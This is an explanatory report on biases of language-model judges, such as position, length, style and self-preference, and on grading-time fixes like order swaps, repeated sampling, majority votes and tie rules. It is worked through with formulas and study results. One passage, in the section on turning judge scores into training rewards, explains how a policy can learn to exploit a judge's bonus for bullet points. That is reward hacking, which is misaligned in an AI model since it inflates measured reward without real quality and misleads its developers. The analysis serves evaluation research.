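# Reducing the biases of LLM judges at grading time: order swaps, calibration, reference answers, rubrics and juries

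## What an LLM judge is and what can be corrected while it grades

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade text, usually text that another language model wrote. The judge receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. Developers use judges to compare models on open-ended tasks, where no program can check an answer against a key, and to produce rewards for training new models. Judges cost far less than human graders, but some of their errors are biased, for instance toward the answer that comes first in the prompt or toward the longer one. An evaluator can reduce some of these biases without retraining the judge, by changing the prompt, running the judge more than once or combining its outputs differently.

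The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, following their earlier blog post on the chatbot Vicuna. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level labellers, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. The paper also describes several of the errors that later work has tried to correct.

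### Judging one answer, two or a list

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes three common judging formats. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single answer, for example giving one summary of a news article 4 out of 5. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers, such as two summaries of the same article, and names the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set at once, for example ordering five documents from a search engine by relevance.

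Grading ten models takes ten pointwise scores per question, or 45 pairwise comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more when the evaluator changes the judge model. The two formats can also disagree, as when an answer with a pointwise score of 5 loses a pairwise comparison to one that scored 4. Pairwise verdicts can also be inconsistent with each other, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C may not prefer A to C. So a fix that works on pairwise verdicts may not work on pointwise scores, which matters for training because the reward is often a pointwise score.

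### Four biases

Position bias means favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by generating two similar answers from the same model and swapping their order. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 75% of cases.

Verbosity bias means favouring a longer answer whose extra length adds nothing. To test for it, the same team took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time.

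Style bias means favouring an answer for its formatting or presentation when the content is the same. A judge may prefer headings and bullet points, or things that look like evidence. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and citation markers to answers without changing the substance. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 picked the version with these additions 85.8% of the time. Added length did not explain the effect, since source labels alone were among the strongest triggers.

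Self-preference means favouring answers written by the judge itself or by a model of its family. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because answers by different models also differ in quality, and the two effects are hard to separate. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, however, and they declined to conclude that the bias was real.

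*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes twelve kinds of bias, including a tendency to side with a stated majority and a tendency to trust an answer that contains an invented book reference.

### Score = quality + bias + noise

A simple model helps in sorting out what each fix can do:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the variation between repeated judgments of the same input, and it averages to zero. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many repetitions, so it shifts judgments in a consistent direction. True quality is an idealisation that nobody observes, so in practice human preferences or a verified answer stand in for it.

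Averaging k independent runs of the judge on the same prompt reduces the variance of the noise to 1/k of its single-run value, but it leaves the bias unchanged because the bias is the same in every run. If an evaluator instead judges a pair of answers twice, swapping their order, position bias raises answer A's margin in one run and lowers it in the other. Averaging the two margins cancels this bias to the extent that the effect is the same size in both orders. A bias toward longer answers remains because it favors the same answer in both runs. A procedure can therefore remove an error only if it makes that error vary between runs, and extra calls do not remove a bias if nothing relevant to it changes.

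*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models a benchmark score with separate terms for the difficulty of the question, the randomness of the answering model, the fixed leniency of each judge, and residual noise. Adding questions and answers shrinks the random terms but not the leniency term. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a small Qwen model's answers an average of 5.99 out of 10, while Llama 3.3 70B gave them 8.39, with margins of error around 0.2. More questions would narrow those margins but not close the gap between the judges. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score. The method measures each judge against the mean of five judges, so it counts any bias that all five share as answer quality.

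The model also implies that a fix can damage the quality term. If an instruction makes the judge respond to only half of each real difference between answers, the missing half is an error that always pushes the comparison toward a tie. This reduces the judge's ability to tell apart answers of different quality, usually called resolution. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* includes this ability in its statistical model of judging by giving every judge a "discrimination" parameter, which sets how strongly the judge's verdict responds to the panel's consensus about an item, separately from any general lean toward one candidate.

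*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) derives its parameters from the judges' verdict probabilities, without labels for which verdicts were wrong, so these parameters also describe a judge relative to its panel.

### How to tell whether a fix worked

The most common measure of a judge is its agreement with humans, meaning the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The figure depends heavily on how ties are counted. The 85% for GPT-4 leaves them out. When ties were included, and verdicts that flipped under a swapped order were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also depends on which models are being compared. Zheng and colleagues found that it rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two competing models widened.

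Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compares nine fixes across five judges and reports a best result of 71.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 36%. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, as Zhao and colleagues point out. For two annotators who agree on 184 of 200 pairs, 183 of them labelled "equivalent", kappa is about 0.07 despite 92% raw agreement, assuming two labels and evenly split disagreements.

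Consistency under swapped order is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two answers trade places. It needs no human labels, but it doesn't measure whether the verdict is right, since a judge that always declares a tie scores 100%. It also mixes position bias with noise, because some verdicts would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Ye and colleagues separate the two by computing a robustness rate (verdicts unchanged after they inject a bias) and a consistency rate (verdicts unchanged when they simply ask again). If 95% of a judge's verdicts stay the same on repetition and 80% stay the same after the injection, only the 15-point difference is a sign of bias.

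The most direct measure is signed bias on pairs of equal quality. Soumik defines it as the probability that the judge prefers the answer with the suspect feature, minus the probability that it prefers the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge scores 0. Soumik's five judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, scored at most 0.04 for position. For style, they scored between 0.10 and 0.76, where a positive score means preferring markdown formatting to plain prose. Verbosity scores ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter answer.

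These findings depend on the paired answers being equally good, but formatted answers may be easier to read and deserve to win. Soumik checked this with two annotators on 30 pairs. The check was small, but the gap between the annotators and most of the judges was large. The annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

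### Less bias without more agreement

A judge with less bias does not necessarily agree with people more. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one formatted and one plain answer, and humans prefer the formatted answer in 50 and the plain one in the other 50.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the formatted answer is better (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| Correct where the plain answer is better (of 50) | 25 | 35 |
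| Verdicts for formatted / for plain | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Agreement with humans | 70% | 70% |

The fix removes the judge's 40-point bias toward formatting, but the judge still makes 30 errors, now spread evenly over the two sides. This may improve a leaderboard, because evenly spread errors do less to favour one model over another, but the individual verdicts are no more accurate overall.

In practice, a correction can reduce a bias without noticeably raising agreement. When Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Pro reason step by step before its verdict, style bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60, but agreement on MT-Bench only went from 66.0% to 66.2%, a change well within the margin of error. Style bias and agreement were measured on different sets of pairs, so agreement may have barely changed because formatting decided few of the MT-Bench verdicts in the first place. Agreement can also rise without style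 bias falling. Combining step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and an order swap raised the agreement of Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a related case for pointwise yes-or-no grading. When most of the examples in the judge's prompt were accepted answers, the judge accepted too many answers, which inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but left the judge unreliable on individual items. The experiment covers only one pairing of answering model and judge, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

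### Fixes at grading time, and retraining

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for improving judges into tuning and prompting. Tuning changes the judge's weights, for example by training it on judgments that humans have labelled. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the evaluator instead swaps the order of answers, adds rules or references, shows worked examples, or brings in several judges at grading time. This report groups adjusting the judge's scores afterward with prompting, since it also leaves the weights unchanged.

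Retraining a judge requires labelled data and a model whose weights the evaluator can change, and most of the effort comes up front. A grading-time fix works even on a commercial model accessed through an API, and the evaluator can drop it at any time, but any extra calls it needs must be made for every judgment. Retraining also does not guarantee that a bias will be removed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that Skywork-Reward-V2, a model trained specifically to score answers, remains highly susceptible to several biases.

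Using a more accurate judge reduces order bias somewhat. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that, among eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored higher. The reward can be a judge's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used method for turning rewards into updates. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, 64 in that paper. Each answer i gets a reward r_i, and GRPO computes its advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of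 the group) / (standard deviation of the group). Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained reward model, while *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a judge's rubric score directly as r_i.

Subtracting the mean changes which judge errors matter. Suppose four answers get 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A judge that adds 0.1 to every score produces the same advantages, because the mean also rises by 0.1. But if only the second answer gets the extra 0.1, for its bullet points, the advantages become +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training now encourages one of the two middle answers and discourages the other, although they were equally good. By the same logic, a judge that gives every answer the same score provides no training signal. *Correct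 Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with an execution test. Partial ties are a milder version of the problem, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the lost resolution by the share of tied pairs in a group.

Dividing by the spread can turn a small difference in scores into a large advantage. If the scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, the last answer receives an advantage of +1.73, more than the best answer in the first example, which had a larger lead. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training a recommender, where the reward was the share of human responders who had named an item. An item named by one of 40 responders could earn the same advantage as one named by all 40, although the paper treats this as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

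Random noise also passes through the formula. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's reward as the true reward plus an independent random error. Subtracting the group mean leaves each answer with its own error minus the group's average error. With eight answers, this difference still has seven eighths of the original error variance, enough to give some answers an advantage of the wrong sign. These mistakes partly cancel over many updates, but a bonus for bullet points has the same sign in every group where it appears, so the policy can learn to use bullet points to raise its reward. This is one route to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

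## Repeated sampling: removing noise and leaving bias

The simplest grading-time fix is to run the judge several times on the same prompt and average the scores. If we model a score as quality plus bias plus noise, averaging can remove only the noise.

Call the answer's true quality t and the judge's bias b, and let run i add noise e_i, with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of N runs is then t + b + ē, where ē is the average of the N noise terms, so its error is b + ē. Squaring the error gives b² + 2bē + ē². The middle term is zero in expectation because the noise has mean 0. If the runs are independent, the expected value of ē² is σ²/N, which leaves

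mean squared error = b² + σ²/N

Suppose a judge scores a certain kind of answer 0.4 points too high on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.

| Runs averaged | Bias² | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Four runs remove almost two thirds of the error, but no number of runs brings it below 0.16.

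A standard deviation of 1 is realistic for some judges. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 answers. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word, and the average standard deviation of the judge's scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's mean scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures.

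### Majority votes

When the judge gives verdicts instead of scores, the evaluator can take the majority. If each run has probability p of giving the right verdict on a question, the majority of nine independent runs is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

For p = 0.7, the vote is right about 90% of the time. For p = 0.4, it is right only about 27% of the time, so voting raises the judge's chance of error on that question from 60% to about 73%. This can happen when the worse answer is longer and the judge favors longer answers.

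With enough votes, the majority verdict is right on every question where p is above one half and wrong on every question where p is below it. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of the two kinds of question above, nine votes raise accuracy only from 55% to about 58%. Repeated verdicts also look more trustworthy than they are, because a judge can be consistently wrong. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested whether the spread of a judge's repeated scores could flag its mistakes, and found only a weak correlation of −0.13 between variance and correctness.

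A stricter voting rule can offset a bias whose direction is known. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared single runs with a rule that passes a proof only if all three runs pass it. The rule raised agreement with the reference labels from 0.851 to 0.888 for GPT-OSS and from 0.810 to 0.849 for Gemma, two judges that passed too many proofs. It did not improve on the best single run for DeepSeek, whose errors were already balanced. The rule makes the judge harsher, since a proof with a 40% chance of passing one run has only a 6% chance of passing all three. It does little about a bad proof that the judge passes every time.

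### Measuring noise and bias separately

Ye and colleagues separate noise from bias by comparing how often verdicts change on repetition with how often they change after a controlled edit. The direction of the changes also helps separate the two. Suppose repetition changes 6 of 100 verdicts, and padding one answer changes 20, with 16 moving toward the longer version and 4 away from it. Noise alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the surplus of 12 toward the longer version is a sign of verbosity bias.

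Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, gave this separation a formula. They imagine the verdict X that a judge would give without noise, and the verdict Z that an evaluator actually observes. Flipping noise is the difference between the two: with probability q, Z is the opposite of X. If the noise-free judge matches human preference with probability p_X, the observed rate is

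p_Z = (1 − q) p_X + q (1 − p_X)

and solving for p_X gives

p_X = (p_Z − q) / (1 − 2q)

Wei and colleagues then define position bias as the corrected accuracy when the answer that humans prefer comes first, minus the corrected accuracy when it comes second. Length bias is the corrected accuracy when humans prefer the longer answer, minus the corrected accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. It measures how much more the judge favours long answers than the human labellers do, so a judge with the same preference for length as the labellers scores zero.

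If a judge is right 80% of the time when the preferred answer is first and 60% when it is second, its raw position bias is 0.20. With q = 0.1 in both orders, correction changes the two accuracies to 0.875 and 0.625, so the underlying bias is 0.25. Noise hides part of the bias in this case because random flips pull both accuracies toward 0.5. Noise can also create an apparent bias if one order is noisier than the other, so the method measures q separately for each order.

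The method overestimates q. Wei and colleagues ask the judge the same question five times and take the share of pairs of runs that disagree as q. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, so under their own model this share equals 2q(1 − q), which is nearly 2q when q is small. In the example, the estimate would be 0.18 instead of 0.10, and the corrected bias would be 0.31. An evaluator can recover q from a disagreement rate d with q = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2. The mistake matters little for a stable judge such as GPT-4o, whose repeated verdicts on summaries disagreed about 3% of the time at the team's chosen temperature of 0.1.

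Even at that low temperature, all the judges favoured longer answers more than humans did. GPT-4o's position bias on summaries was +0.02 with one prompt template and −0.15 (favouring the second answer) with another. Repeating either prompt would only reproduce the same bias.

### How noisy recent judges are

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. The rate at which two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805. The true rates could be higher, because the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of running the judge again.

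The noise was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari treats these as close calls, though an ambiguous prompt could also make the verdict vary. This pattern fits poorly with the formula above, which assumes that all questions in a group have the same flipping rate and that this rate does not depend on whether the noise-free verdict is right.

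In a pilot on 80 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdicts at almost the same rate in both answer orders, 2.86% and 2.89%. This noise was separate from any steady preference for a position. However, the two answering models differed in quality, and a closer match might have shown more.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a higher figure for two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 runs per question at temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The test had only 29 questions, chosen so that both answers were good. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so position bias may explain some of the changes.

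The two studies also define flip rate differently. If a judge prefers A in eight runs out of ten and B in two, Yagubyan's measure is 20%, the share of minority verdicts. Ayyagari's is 36%, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. Readers need to convert published rates to the same measure before comparing them.

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, provides the clearest recent evidence on how much judge error is noise. It tested 11 judge configurations, three runs each, on 402 human-labelled yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 0 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 98.0% of the criteria, but its accuracy was 84.25%. A majority vote raised that to 84.33%, and no configuration gained more than 0.42 points from voting. Almost all of the judge's disagreement with the labels therefore persisted across runs. Some of it may reflect debatable labels,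 since the annotators initially disagreed in 65 cases and settled them by discussion.

### Temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it, even though the judge then picks the most probable next word each time and should, in principle, give identical output. In Yagubyan's study, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The usual explanation is that rounding in the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests and which hardware runs them, though neither Yagubyan nor Ayyagari isolated the cause. In the study of mathematical proofs, the judge whose requests went to ten providers also had the largest spread between runs, which fits this explanation, but with only three judges it could be a coincidence.

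A repeatable verdict can still be biased. For a judge that outputs only "A" or "B", temperature 0 selects the more probable verdict, the same one a majority vote over unlimited samples would select. It removes noise with a single call but, like the vote, makes systematic errors consistent.

Scores behave differently, because a judge at temperature 0 gives only its most likely score and ignores the rest of the distribution. If a judge gives an answer 7 with probability 0.40, 8 with 0.35 and 9 with 0.25, temperature 0 produces 7, while the average of many samples approaches 7.85. That average can separate two answers that would otherwise tie at 7. If an API provides the probabilities of the possible scores, an evaluator can compute the average from a single call.

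A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is another exception, because the most probable chain of words may not lead to the verdict that most chains reach. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found a trade-off between repeatability and performance when sampling was turned off. With sampling on, the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than a single run was on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than even the best of the three.

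Wei and colleagues found that temperature had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-4o, which was 66.5% on summaries at temperature 0 and 65.7% at 0.7. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 55.4% to 49.8%. Their measure counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the preferred answer in both orders, so it penalises noise heavily.

Temperature hardly affects some inconsistencies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scored two Qwen3 judges for instability within pairs of answers and for violations of a consistent ordering. On its harder questions, the smaller judge's instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

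### Samples that are not independent

The term σ²/N assumes that each run brings fresh noise. If a fraction ρ of the noise variance is common to all the runs, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If each run's error has standard deviation σ = 1 and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ = 0.3, averaging nine runs reduces the variance to 0.38. Three independent runs would reduce it further, to 0.33. More runs cannot bring the variance below 0.30, because that part comes from error the runs share. On a single question, this shared error is indistinguishable from bias.

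Caching is one cause of misleading agreement between repeated verdicts. If a service returns the same cached verdict nine times, the verdicts agree perfectly, but the evaluator has only one sample. Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each prompt so that the service has to run the judge again.

Repeated runs of the same prompt also share the effect of its wording. When Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Spreading the runs over several wordings should average out part of that effect, although neither Yagubyan nor Wei and colleagues tested this. Randomising the order of the answers between runs applies the same principle to position bias.

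### How many samples are worth paying for

Each further sample removes less noise than the one before. In the worked example, the second run removes 0.50 from the mean squared error, the fifth removes 0.05 and the tenth about 0.01. Noise and bias contribute equally to the error when N = σ²/b², which is 6.25 here. Beyond about six runs, most of the remaining error is bias, which more sampling doesn't reduce, so money is better spent on reducing the bias.

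Measured gains also level off early. Yagubyan's judges matched their own 50-run majority verdicts 86.6% of the time with one run, about 90% with three and 95% with eleven. The noisiest half of the questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure how quickly repeated runs converge on a judge's majority verdict, which may be wrong.

Lail and Markham measured accuracy against correct answers on RewardBench 2, where the judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and must give the best one the highest score. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 at temperature 1 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and most of the gain came from the first three samples. The cost rose fivefold rather than eightfold because the provider charged for the prompt only once. Eight samples from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost of a single judgment by the large model. Lail and Markham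 work at Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools.

This gain is much larger than the one in *LifeSearch*, and ties explain part of the difference. RewardBench 2 counts a tie as an error, and averaging cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. If those rates cover all ties for first place, the share of questions where a wrong answer won outright rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. Averaging produced finer-grained scores, which broke ties in favor of wrong answers as well as right ones. Averaging has much less to improve when the judge applies a yes-or-no criterion at temperature 0.

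The best use of a budget also depends on the evaluator's goal. For ranking models, extra questions usually help more than extra runs. In Ayyagari's ten-model ranking on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs, and removing all of its run-to-run noise would not have reduced that number. Ayyagari still recommends at least five runs so that a leaderboard can report its noise.

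For individual verdicts, it is sensible to start with three runs and add more only where they disagree. The extra runs then go to close cases, where sampling can change the outcome. If only two runs are available for a pair of answers, judging the pair once in each order averages the noise just as well as two runs in the same order, and it also counteracts position bias.

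## Swapping the order of answers

An order swap runs the judge twice on the same pair of answers, once with each answer first, and combines the two results. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that the order can change which answer wins. ChatGPT compared its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4, judging the same answers, favored the answer shown first, and Vicuna won 51.3% from first place and 23.8% from second. Both judges showed these biases even though the prompt instructed them not to let the order affect their judgment.

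### Why a swap cancels a constant bias

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. Suppose that, without any position effect, the judge's log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B would be d. Suppose also that coming first adds a fixed amount b to an answer's log-odds of winning. The log-odds that A wins are then

A first: d + b

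A second: d − b

and their mean is d, whatever the size of b.

If d = 0.3 and b = 0.8, answer A wins with probability 0.75 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.3, or a probability of 0.57, and averaging the two probabilities gives 0.56. Both methods correctly favour A. They always agree on the winner when b is constant, but a large b pulls the averaged probability toward one half. If b were 3, that average would be only 0.51.

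The same idea can be applied to scores. Wang and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10 for each answer and averaged it over six runs, three in each order. They compared this with six runs in a single random order. Agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT when both orders were used. With 80 questions, those gains amount to between one and three questions, so they are only weak evidence that using both orders helps.

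### When the bias depends on the pair

Measuring b once and subtracting it from every verdict would avoid the second call, but this suits only judges that lean mostly one way. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates one such offset per judge from swapped pairs of news summaries: −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value means a lean toward the second answer. Claude Haiku chose the second answer in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one, so a single offset describes its bias fairly well. DeepSeek chose the second answer both times on 68 pairs and the first both times on 38. These opposite effects partly cancel in its average offset, so subtracting that offset would correct few of them.

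Yagubyan found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1-mini. The first answer won most runs on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall bias, but position had a significant effect on 24 of the 29.

Swapping works despite this variation because it compares each pair with itself. If the offset is 0.2 for one pair and 1.5 for another, each still cancels. The cancellation fails when the offset depends on which of the two answers comes first. Suppose coming first is worth 1.2 to answer A but only 0.4 to answer B. The two orders give d + 1.2 and d − 0.4, and their mean is d + 0.4. The remaining 0.4 looks like a real preference for A, and repeating the swap on the same pair would not reveal the error.

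Counting changed verdicts also doesn't show how large the position effect is. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instead measures the gap between the judgments in the two orders. Omitting step-by-step reasoning always reduced the mean squared gap, even where it increased the mean absolute gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so there were probably fewer very large gaps without the reasoning.

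### Four ways to handle order

The table applies four methods to the example with d = 0.3 and b = 0.8. It assumes that a judge asked for a verdict always gives its more probable one.

| Method | Calls per pair | Result for the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | 2 | A, with probability 0.56 | Needs scores or probabilities |
| Tie rule | 2 | Tie | Erases small preferences |
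| Drop inconsistent pairs | 2 | No verdict | Loses mostly close pairs |
| Random order | 1 | Whichever answer comes first | Each verdict keeps its bias |

Averaging the judge's results across both orders keeps the most information, but it requires the judge to give more than a choice between A and B. With one such choice per order, an evaluator can only check whether the two verdicts agree.

The tie rule, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, records a tie when the verdicts from the two orders disagree. In the example, A wins both orders only if d is above 0.8, and B wins both only if d is below −0.8. Every preference between those limits becomes a tie, so the rule hides the most preferences for judges with the strongest position bias. *JudgeLM* (2023) calls the rule a compromise that doubles judging time without making the judge more reliable. The rule still makes a leaderboard fairer, even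 though the judge itself is no better, because neither model gains from its place in the prompt. Developers also use swaps when they generate preference data for training, as Li and colleagues note.

When the judge samples its verdicts at random, dropping inconsistent pairs removes b from the odds among the surviving verdicts. The odds of two verdicts for A against two for B are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d). In the example, about 44% of such double judgments would survive, and A would win 65% of those. But pairs with a large quality gap are more likely to survive, so the evaluator compares models on less data, skewed toward easier comparisons.

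Randomising the order needs only one call per comparison. Each model's answer comes first about half the time, so position bias adds noise but doesn't favour either model on average. This is often enough for ranking models, where the evaluator can use the saved calls for more questions, but it does not make any single verdict more trustworthy.

A fixed answer order can invalidate a test of the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a standard way of loading RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, that always puts the preferred answer first. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for every judge with this order, because the correct label never varies. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

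### What the tie rule costs when there is a clear winner

Suppose every pair has one correct winner and the judge never declares a tie in a single run. Let c be the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, and f the share on which its verdict flips when the order is swapped. The judge is right on each flipped pair in one order and wrong in the other, so a single run in random order is right on c + f/2 of the pairs on average. The tie rule turns every flipped pair into a tie. If ties count as errors, accuracy falls by f/2, to c.

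For example, a judge might get 70 of 100 pairs right in both orders, get 10 wrong in both and flip on 20. Its single-run accuracy is 80%. The same verdicts give 70% under the tie rule, 80% if each tie counts as half correct, and 87.5% if ties are left out, though that last figure covers only 80 pairs.

The tie rule lowers some judges' scores much more than others'. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured flip rates of 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If none of the single verdicts were ties, the rule would lower GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points and Gemini's by 1 point. Judges that flip often tend to make more mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found a rank correlation of 0.80 between judges' inconsistency and their error rates on adversarial pairs, where the worse answer is written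 to look appealing.

When two answers are equally good, a tie is the right verdict, so the rule can improve accuracy. The f/2 loss applies only to pairs in which one answer is better.

### How often the order changes the verdict

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied position bias in 15 judges with over 150,000 judgments, in a paper that shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with Soumik's. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark, and measured three things:

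- Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always chooses the first answer to +1 for one that always chooses the second.

Claude 3 Haiku's results on DevBench show why all three measures are useful. Its repetition stability was 0.90, but its position consistency was only 0.23 and its preference fairness was 0.75. Repeating the prompt would have made its verdicts look reliable, but swapping the answers showed that it usually chose whichever came second.

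The direction of the bias also changed between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost balanced on MT-Bench, at 0.01, but leaned toward the second answer on DevBench, at 0.22. GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean toward the first answer. Applying an offset measured on one task may therefore make verdicts worse on another.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the quality gap between answers strongly affects consistency, while the length of the prompt hardly matters. The first result is partly due to their method. They infer the gap from the judge's own win rates and count inconsistent pairs as ties. Ties pull the win rate toward one half, so the measured gap cannot be large when consistency is low.

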